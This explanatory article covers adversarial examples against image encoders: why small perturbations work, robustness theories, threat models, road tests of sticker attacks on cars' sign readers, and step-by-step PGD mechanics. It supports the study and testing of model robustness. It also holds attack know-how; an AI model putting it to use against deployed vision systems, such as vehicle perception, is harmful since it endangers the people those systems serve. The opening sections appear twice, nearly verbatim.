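# Testing deep visual encoders against small pixel perturbations with projected gradient descent, from image classifiers to control loops

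## What adversarial perturbations are and why small ones work

A deep visual encoder is the part of a neural network that maps an image to a list of numbers, called a feature vector or embedding, that later parts of a system use in place of the pixels. The head turns those numbers into an output. It may be a classifier that names an object, a regressor that estimates a distance, a language model or a control policy. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, within a stated limit, that makes the output wrong, and the changed image is called an adversarial example. Such changes can be too small for a person to notice. The standard way to look for them is projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that takes many small gradient steps.

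Training fits a network's parameters θ by lowering a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output for image x departs from the correct answer y. An attack holds θ fixed and changes the image instead. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, can also compute ∇ₓL, the rate at which the loss changes with the brightness of each pixel channel. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute this gradient. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters or gradients and works from the model's outputs or a substitute model.

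Limiting the change δ requires a norm, which measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel channel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each channel change by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every channel of a 224 × 224 colour image by this full amount gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2.

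*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can search all the allowed perturbations, so published figures give the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and the term usually refers to this measured share. The measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy as defined, since a better attack may find errors that the stated one missed.

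### Discovery and the linear argument

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a numerical optimiser to find small changes to an image that would alter the label a deep classifier assigned to it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some of the altered images looked identical to the originals. Gaussian noise of the same size barely raised the error rate. Images altered by the optimiser often also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, a property known as transfer. The researchers tentatively suggested that adversarial images lie in pockets of the input space that random sampling would almost never hit.

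Isolated pockets make transfer puzzling, because separately trained networks would have to share them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough. Take a score s = w·x that is linear in the input. Adding δ changes it by w·δ. If no channel may move by more than ε, the largest change comes from moving every channel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

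δ = ε·sign(w), which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (Under an ℓ2 budget the best direction is w itself, and the change is ε‖w‖₂.)

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If every weight has magnitude 0.001, so that no single input matters much, and ε = 8/255, then ‖w‖₁ is about 150.5 and the aligned change is about 4.7. Moving each input by only 1/150.5, or roughly 1.7 brightness levels, would reduce a score of 1 to zero.

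If each channel instead moves up or down by the same 8 levels, independently and with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. The expected change is zero and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂, about 0.012. The aligned change of 4.7 is larger by a factor of √d, about 388. (With weights of unequal size the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which never exceeds √d.) Random noise would need an amplitude about twelve times the full brightness range to typically produce a change that large.

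This is why random noise is a poor test. A model can keep its accuracy under noise of a given size and fail completely under an aligned change of the same size. Training with random noise also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random noise added to the images. The networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

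Changing the sign of a score, however, produces an adversarial example only if the input moves in a direction to which the model is sensitive and the true label is not. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a step that exactly reverses a linear score by moving every channel by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ in the direction that pushes the score toward the opposite sign. The textbook also models the true label as a linear rule with its own weights. If the two sets of weights were the same, the step would change the true class along with the prediction, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

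### How far linearity goes in a deep network

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Replacing w with the loss gradient gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the gradient's sign. The linear formula is exact for logistic regression, where a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate on classifying 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The 89.4% above is for a network with non-linear layers under the same budget. This budget lets each pixel change by a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

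*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the linear explanation. Many networks compute piecewise linear functions, and the study located the points where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line between two images. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, with more crossings in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the result rules out only the strict version, in which both images share one piece. A path can cross many pieces with nearly the same slope, and the linear explanation only requires the first-order estimate to be accurate enough that the perturbation still moves the score across the decision boundary.

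Two other observations seem to me harder for linearity as a complete account.

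## What adversarial perturbations are and why small ones work

A deep visual encoder is the part of a neural network that maps an image to a feature vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that later parts of a system use in place of the pixels. The head turns those numbers into an output. It may be a classifier that names an object, a regressor that estimates a distance, a language model or a control policy. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, within a stated limit, that makes the output wrong, and the changed image is called an adversarial example. These perturbations can be too small for a person to notice. The standard way to look for them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps.

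Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the network's output for image x gets further from the correct answer y. An attack keeps θ fixed and changes x instead. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute ∇ₓL, the rate at which the loss changes with the brightness of each pixel channel. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute this gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and works from the model's outputs or a substitute model.

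A norm measures the size of the change δ, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel channel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every channel change by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. Changing every channel of a 224 × 224 colour image by this full amount gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2.

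*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can search every allowed perturbation, so published figures give the share of images that survive a stated attack, and "robust accuracy" usually refers to this measured share. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy as defined, since a better attack may find errors that the stated one missed.

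### Discovery and the linear argument

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a numerical optimiser could find small changes to an image that altered the label a deep classifier gave it. People could not tell the altered ImageNet photographs from the originals. Gaussian noise of the same size barely raised the error rate. The altered images also often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, a property called transfer. The paper tentatively suggested that adversarial images lie in rare pockets of the input space that random sampling would almost never hit.

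Isolated pockets make transfer puzzling, because separately trained networks would have to share them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough. Take a score s = w·x that is linear in the input. Adding δ changes it by w·δ. If no channel may move by more than ε, the largest change comes from moving every channel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

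δ = ε·sign(w), which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (Under an ℓ2 budget the best direction is w itself, and the change is ε‖w‖₂.)

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.001, so that no single input matters much, and ε = 8/255. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 150.5 and the aligned change, ε‖w‖₁, is about 4.7. A score of 1 would fall to zero if each input moved against the sign of its weight by 1/150.5, or roughly 1.7 brightness levels.

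If each channel instead moves up or down by the same 8 levels, independently and with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. The expected change is zero and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂, about 0.012. The aligned change is larger than this standard deviation by a factor of √d, about 388. With weights of unequal size, the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which never exceeds √d. Random signs would produce a typical change of 4.7 only if the noise amplitude were about twelve times the full brightness range, which is impossible in a valid image.

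This is why random noise is a poor test. A model can keep its accuracy under noise of a given size and fail completely under an aligned change of the same size. Training on noisy images also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random noise added to the images. The networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

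However, changing the sign of a score does not always cause an error. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a step that exactly reverses a linear score. It shifts each channel by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ in the direction that pushes the score toward the opposite sign. The textbook also models the true label as a linear rule with its own weights. If those weights matched the model's, the step would change the true class along with the prediction, and no adversarial example would result. The attack must therefore move the input in a direction to which the model is sensitive but the true label is not.

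### How far linearity goes in a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although deep networks are non-linear, their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore replaces w with the loss gradient and takes a single step of size ε along the gradient's sign. For logistic regression, where the linear formula is exact, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s. The 89.4% above comes from the same budget and a network with non-linear layers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

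*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the linear explanation. Many networks compute piecewise linear functions, and the study located the points where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line through the input space. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and there were more crossings in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out the strict version, in which both images lie on the same piece. But a path can cross many pieces with nearly the same slope, and the explanation only requires a first-order estimate accurate enough to move the score across the decision boundary.

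Other evidence suggests that linearity is not a complete explanation. Salvatore and colleagues note that multi-step attacks succeed more often than FGSM. The extra steps would gain nothing if the gradient were constant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust. The linear argument also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people cannot see.

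### Predictive patterns that people do not see

One explanation for why small perturbations work is overfitting. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed that a class boundary can tilt along directions in which natural images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data. If so, better regularisation might remove the problem.

Ilyas and colleagues traced the vulnerability to the data instead. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and unit variance. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst allowed δ for each image. A useful feature that fails this condition helps classify ordinary images but can point to the wrong class under attack. Ordinary training does not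 penalize the use of such features, because the loss depends only on predictive power.

Their main experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled. The researchers took a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a target class t for every training image. They ran 100 PGD steps within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to push the classifier's prediction towards t, then stored the perturbed image with the label t, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels. The network reached 63.3% accuracy when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. It reached 43.7% when the target was always the class after the true one in the list.

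The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence. A network trained on random targets could exploit a slight correlation between visible features and labels. Under the fixed shift, every visible feature is associated with a wrong class, so a network that relied on them would score below chance. The perturbations must therefore carry information about the target class that holds for new images, which overfitting to the training set cannot explain.

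The converse experiment kept only the features that an adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed inputs) had used. Ordinary training on these filtered images gave 85.4% accuracy on unperturbed images and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with about 95% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the originals. Direct adversarial training reached 82.5% robust accuracy, so filtering recovered only part of the available robustness.

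Shared features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data can pick up the same fragile patterns. Across five architectures, those that learned best from the mislabelled set were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. Shared features do not explain every adversarial example, though. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn to classify.

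More recent support comes from the opposite intervention, training networks to favour fragile features. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) did this with face-recognition networks so that training images would be harder to reconstruct. The networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, though they stayed more accurate than networks with rival privacy defences.

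### Too few samples, too many dimensions

Even where robust features exist, a training set may be too small to identify them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes in d dimensions with Gaussian noise around opposite centres θ and −θ, where θ has length √d and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. About ε²√d examples are enough to achieve the same error under an ℓ∞ attack of constant size ε, and no learning algorithm can reduce that number by more than a logarithmic factor.

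This rate follows from the linear formula. Averaging n examples gives weights equal to θ plus noise of order d^(1/4)/√n in each coordinate. The score on a new image is about d, while ‖w‖₁ is about d^(5/4)/√n as long as noise dominates. The estimation errors are harmless individually, but an attack adds them up across coordinates and subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the score, which stays positive only if n exceeds roughly ε²√d.

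On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found a gap between training and test robustness of the kind their theory predicts. An adversarially trained network classified almost all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%. Later theoretical papers qualify the claim that robustness requires more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed that much of the data can be unlabelled, because the stability of a prediction does not depend on the true label. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved for simple distributions that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard models before narrowing it.

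A more pessimistic line of work holds that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for a synthetic dataset of concentric spheres that a given test error limits the average distance to the nearest misclassified point, whatever the model. Shafahi and colleagues later extended the reasoning to images as points in the unit cube. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, an image from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

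1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube.

The difficulty is that U can be too large for the bound to be useful. If a class spreads evenly over a box that covers 99.6% of each channel's range, then with 150,528 channels and ε = 12.2, the density is already so high that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Real classes are far more concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, downscaled the same photographs to several resolutions and found that the volume occupied by each class shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows, contrary to what most such theorems assume. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. The effect of dimension is thus well supported, but they leave open whether it comes from the data's geometry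 or from network architecture.

Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident, then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples varied. For a standard ImageNet classifier, they estimated over 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with fewer dimensions.

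The measured dimension and the distance from noise are not independent. Uniform noise varies in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a short gradient ascent from noise, the resulting samples will have nearly full dimension. Neither measurement establishes the direction of causation.

### Where the explanations fit together

Several of these accounts are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues regard the need for more data as a consequence of their own view, because robust training discards fragile features and leaves less usable information in each image. The linear sum then describes how an attack exploits the features that ordinary training retains. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) adds a mechanism inside the encoder. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions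 for different concepts overlap and a push along one also moves others. In synthetic settings with controlled overlap, this interference was enough to create vulnerability.

The two groups disagree about what it would take to make classifiers robust to small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues dispute the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, because researchers can already train reasonably robust classifiers. They view fragile features as real signals that designers must exclude by imposing human priorities on training. Salvatore and colleagues reply that robust networks not only ignore particular features but also compress the entire region of inputs assigned to a class. They don't expect networks to be fully robust until those regions are as narrow as human concepts. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks they sampled, the regions still had about 250 dimensions, compared with about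 10 for natural images by the same measure.

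## Choosing the attacker and the perturbation budget

Robust accuracy depends on the threat model, which specifies the attacker's knowledge, permitted changes and goal. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. Seven-step PGD attacks with the same perturbation budget reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, 64.2% or 86.0%, depending on which network supplied the gradients.

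### The norm and the budget

At the usual budgets, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms each allow changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 channel values. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 attack within that budget can change a single channel value by 127 levels, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. A model that withstands one attack may therefore fail under the other. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

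Neither norm matches human vision closely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any such norm. But a norm makes evaluation automatic. If no change smaller than ε can alter what an image shows, every image within that distance keeps the original's label, and nobody has to inspect the perturbed images.

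This only works if ε is small enough. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each channel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label. They set their CIFAR-10 budget at 8 levels out of 255 but don't explain why in the main text. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. They took these thresholds from earlier papers, reasoning that changes of this size should leave the true label intact.

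That requirement sets a ceiling on ε, but many smaller values would also meet it. The two budgets are therefore conventions, useful mainly for comparing models tested in different laboratories. They are not equally hard tests. The ImageNet budget is half as large per channel, but a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the largest allowed change has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for CIFAR-10.

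Accuracy at one budget is also a poor guide to accuracy at a slightly larger one. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against perturbations of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded that size. Plotting accuracy against ε shows such a drop, which a single accuracy number would hide.

### What the attacker knows

The three accuracies at the start of this section come from attackers with different knowledge. The white-box attack lowered accuracy to 50.0%, and to 45.8% when run for 20 steps. The other two are transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on a substitute model. Accuracy was 64.2% when the substitute was an independently trained copy of the robust network, and 86.0% when it was a copy trained only on unperturbed images. This last attack barely lowered accuracy, even though the target had many adversarial examples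 within the budget. A transfer attack may therefore fail only because the attacker chose a poor substitute.

White-box testing is useful because its result does not depend on keeping the model secret. An attacker with the parameters can do anything an attacker without them can, so a model that resisted every white-box attack would also resist the others. However, a white-box failure does not show that an outsider could find the same perturbation. That depends on whether a good substitute model exists, or on how often the outsider can query the target.

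Query access can be enough if the attacker is free to make visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random position and angle across MNIST digits and submitted the images to the robust network from Mądry and colleagues. Causing an error took a median of six queries. People could still read the digits, but the lines were far outside the budget the network had been trained for. A service can limit query attacks by restricting the number of submissions or banning an account after the first suspicious one.

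### Which errors count, and on how many images

An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong output. For example, someone trying to get a video past a copyright filter needs only a missed match, but someone trying to unlock a stolen phone must get the face-recognition system to identify them as the phone's owner.

Robust accuracy normally counts untargeted errors. This is the stricter test, because a model with no untargeted adversarial example has no targeted one either. But confusing two breeds of dog lowers robust accuracy as much as misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and an untargeted result does not show whether an attacker could have forced the second error. When some errors are much more serious than others, a targeted test is more informative.

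The attacker may also have to use one perturbation for many images. PGD usually computes a new δ for each image, which requires access to the image before the model processes it. A universal perturbation is a single δ, computed in advance and added to every image. The best average loss it can achieve satisfies

max over δ of E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] ≤ E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where E is the average over images. The right-hand side lets the attacker choose δ separately for each image, and one of the options is always the universal δ. Per-image attacks therefore give the worst case. A universal attack better represents someone who cannot compute a new perturbation for every camera frame. Its success rate is meaningful only on images that the attacker did not use to compute δ, and resistance to it does not imply resistance to per-image attacks.

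### Changing the scene instead of the image

A digital attack writes exact values into the image after the camera has recorded it. A physical attack changes something the camera sees, usually with a printed patch or poster. The pattern has to work as distance, angle and light change. It covers only part of the scene, but it can change the pixels there by much more than 8/255. Because each kind of attack allows changes that the other does not, robust accuracy at 8/255 does not show whether a printed patch would work.

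Traffic signs are the usual example. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed-limit signs and no access to the model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how widely such attacks work. They generated three published attacks, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, with two substitute models each. They drove four recent car models at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun.

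One car could read both types of sign and the others only one, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. The researchers ran each combination three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on research models.

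Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from memory in the cars. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after it disappeared, even if they had detected it for only one second, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are five such moments and the attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each, it hides the sign with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once, so under the same assumptions its probability of success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for memory, some success rates fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

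Memory cannot explain all of the road results. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car that was fooled had memory. Differences between the substitute models and the cars' own detectors probably matter too. The study is also small for the researchers' claim that it represents at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four. They also had to rebuild all three attacks from the published descriptions because none of the original teams had released code.

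### Whether small perturbations are a realistic threat

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack using images indistinguishable from the originals, and where no weaker disguise would work. They found no compelling example. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. A person streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture, since the audience will tolerate it. Many attackers can also choose their starting image, so they can search for one that the model already gets wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unperturbed images make that search easier.

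Evidence about actual attackers supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report finding no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a commercial deep-learning detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In the few others they inspected, they found evasion tricks known for decades.

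*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics carried out some of the supposedly real-world attacks in the literature, with no malicious purpose. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detection, although it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim that no such attack is on record.

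This evidence is stronger for phishing and spam than for cameras. An incident database also records a gradient-based attack only if someone recognises it as one, which is difficult when the change is invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues concede at the end of their slides that they cannot yet prove their claim.

Gilmer and colleagues criticized the many papers that present small perturbations as a security threat. Small budgets can also be justified without a realistic attacker. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. An ideal classifier would not change its answer when a perturbation leaves the true label intact, so any failure reveals a defect, whether or not anyone exploits it. Gilmer and colleagues can accept this and still object, because real designers choose between imperfect models, and the one with higher robust accuracy may make more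 mistakes on ordinary inputs.

The choice then depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times accuracy on unperturbed images plus q times accuracy under attack. With ordinary training, the architecture used by Mądry and colleagues reaches 95.2% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. If this version misclassifies every attacked image, the robust version, which reaches 87.3% on unperturbed images and 45.8% under attack, has higher overall accuracy only when q exceeds about 15%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so the threshold would be lower if an attacker could choose the moments when a mistake does the most damage.

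Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it. He argues that the frequency of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. Gradient attacks find errors of this kind, which supports using PGD as a worst-case probe of sensitivity. The probe is especially relevant to vehicles and robots. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception output in these systems feeds planning and control with little human oversight. Determining whether a wrong output changes the motion requires tests of the whole control loop.

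The digital threat model also accurately describes some real settings. For example, anyone who uploads a file to an image-recognition service controls every pixel. In a vehicle, the attacker would first have to gain control of the software or connection between the camera and the encoder. They could then replace the entire frame, so the main reason to prefer a small perturbation would be to avoid notice.

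*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection algorithms spot perturbations of 8/255 almost perfectly, and that gradient attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution rises. But detection rates against a fixed attack can be misleading. Gilmer and colleagues note that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated many published detectors with attacks that took the detector into account.

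### Official definitions and duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which target a model after training. The taxonomy is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to include measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not set a perturbation norm or budget. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

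## Projected gradient descent, step by step

An attacker who knows a network's parameters θ and may add any perturbation δ from an allowed set S wants to solve

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

For a linear score, the strongest perturbation is ε·sign(w) or its negative. A deep network has no such formula, because its gradient changes as the image changes. PGD therefore takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. Whenever a step leaves S, PGD moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the usual aim is to minimise a function. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out that the attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate.

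### The direction of a step

Let g = ∇ₓL be the gradient at the current image. A small step s changes the loss by approximately g·s, so g takes the place of the weights w in the linear score. The best direction again depends on the norm.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, no entry of s may exceed α in size, so no term gᵢsᵢ can be larger than α|gᵢ|. The sign step reaches all of these limits at once:

s = α·sign(g), with a predicted gain of α‖g‖₁.

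Under the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g·s is at most ‖g‖₂‖s‖₂, with equality when s points along g. The steepest step is therefore

s = α·g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of α‖g‖₂.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps can point in very different directions. If the gradient is g = (3, −0.01), the ℓ∞ step is α(1, −1) and the ℓ2 step is roughly α(1, −0.003). The ℓ∞ norm limits each channel separately, so moving the second channel doesn't reduce how far the first can move. Under ℓ2, the limit applies to the length of the whole step, so nearly all of the movement should go to the first channel, where the gradient is much larger.

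Both formulas ignore the size of the gradient. The standard projected gradient method in optimisation adds a multiple of g itself, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) writes the attack that way. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats the sign step as a gradient step with each coordinate divided by its own magnitude. Another version, which *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* (2025) describes as steepest descent, multiplies sign(g) by ‖g‖₁, so the step shrinks when the gradient does.

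The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. When the network is confident and correct, this loss is almost flat, so a step proportional to the gradient would hardly change the image. A sign step still moves every channel with a non-zero gradient by the full α. Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason for using sign steps, which is that they make α easier to choose. Because α is in the same units as ε, a step of 2 levels with a budget of 8 can reach the edge in four iterations.

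### Returning to the allowed set

Projection replaces a point outside S with the nearest point inside it, measured by Euclidean distance. For an ℓ∞ budget this means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The result must also be a valid image, with every channel between 0 and 1. Both limits apply to one channel at a time, so a single clip can enforce them together:

max(0, x − ε) ≤ x′ ≤ min(1, x + ε),

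where x′ is the perturbed value. With a budget of 8 levels, a channel that starts at level 3 may end anywhere from 0 to 11.

For an ℓ2 budget ε, the projection rescales any δ longer than ε to εδ/‖δ‖₂. To respect the pixel limits as well, Liang and colleagues clip the image to the pixel range first and then shrink δ. The result always satisfies both limits, because shrinking δ moves the image back towards the original and cannot push a channel out of range, but it may not be the nearest point that satisfies them.

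The order of clipping and shrinking matters. Suppose two channels have values 0.9 and 0.5, ε is 0.5, and a step gives δ = (0.5, 0.5). Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.5), which then shrinks to about (0.098, 0.490) and uses the whole budget. Shrinking first gives (0.354, 0.354), which clipping reduces to (0.1, 0.354). This perturbation has length 0.367, so more than a quarter of the budget is unused and the attack is weaker than it should be.

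*Mind the box* (2021) found that the limits on pixel values matter most for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes, because its usual budgets are much larger. These limits can matter for ℓ∞ too. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with MNIST code, clips δ to the budget but never clips the image to the valid range. The background of an MNIST digit is black, so this attack can make pixels darker than black, which no image file can store. If the threat model permits only valid images, an error on such an input should not count against the model.

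### From one step to many

FGSM takes a single sign step of size α = ε from the original image. According to the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), this is often a poor way to maximise the loss, because it uses the gradient at one point to predict the loss across the whole neighbourhood.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an attack on a standard Inception v3 ImageNet classifier that took one sign step towards the class the classifier considered least likely. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 27.2% with a budget of 8 levels, but only to 29.5% with a budget of 16. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so accuracy under the worst perturbation cannot be higher. The attack did worse with the larger budget because it had to use the whole budget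 in a single step.

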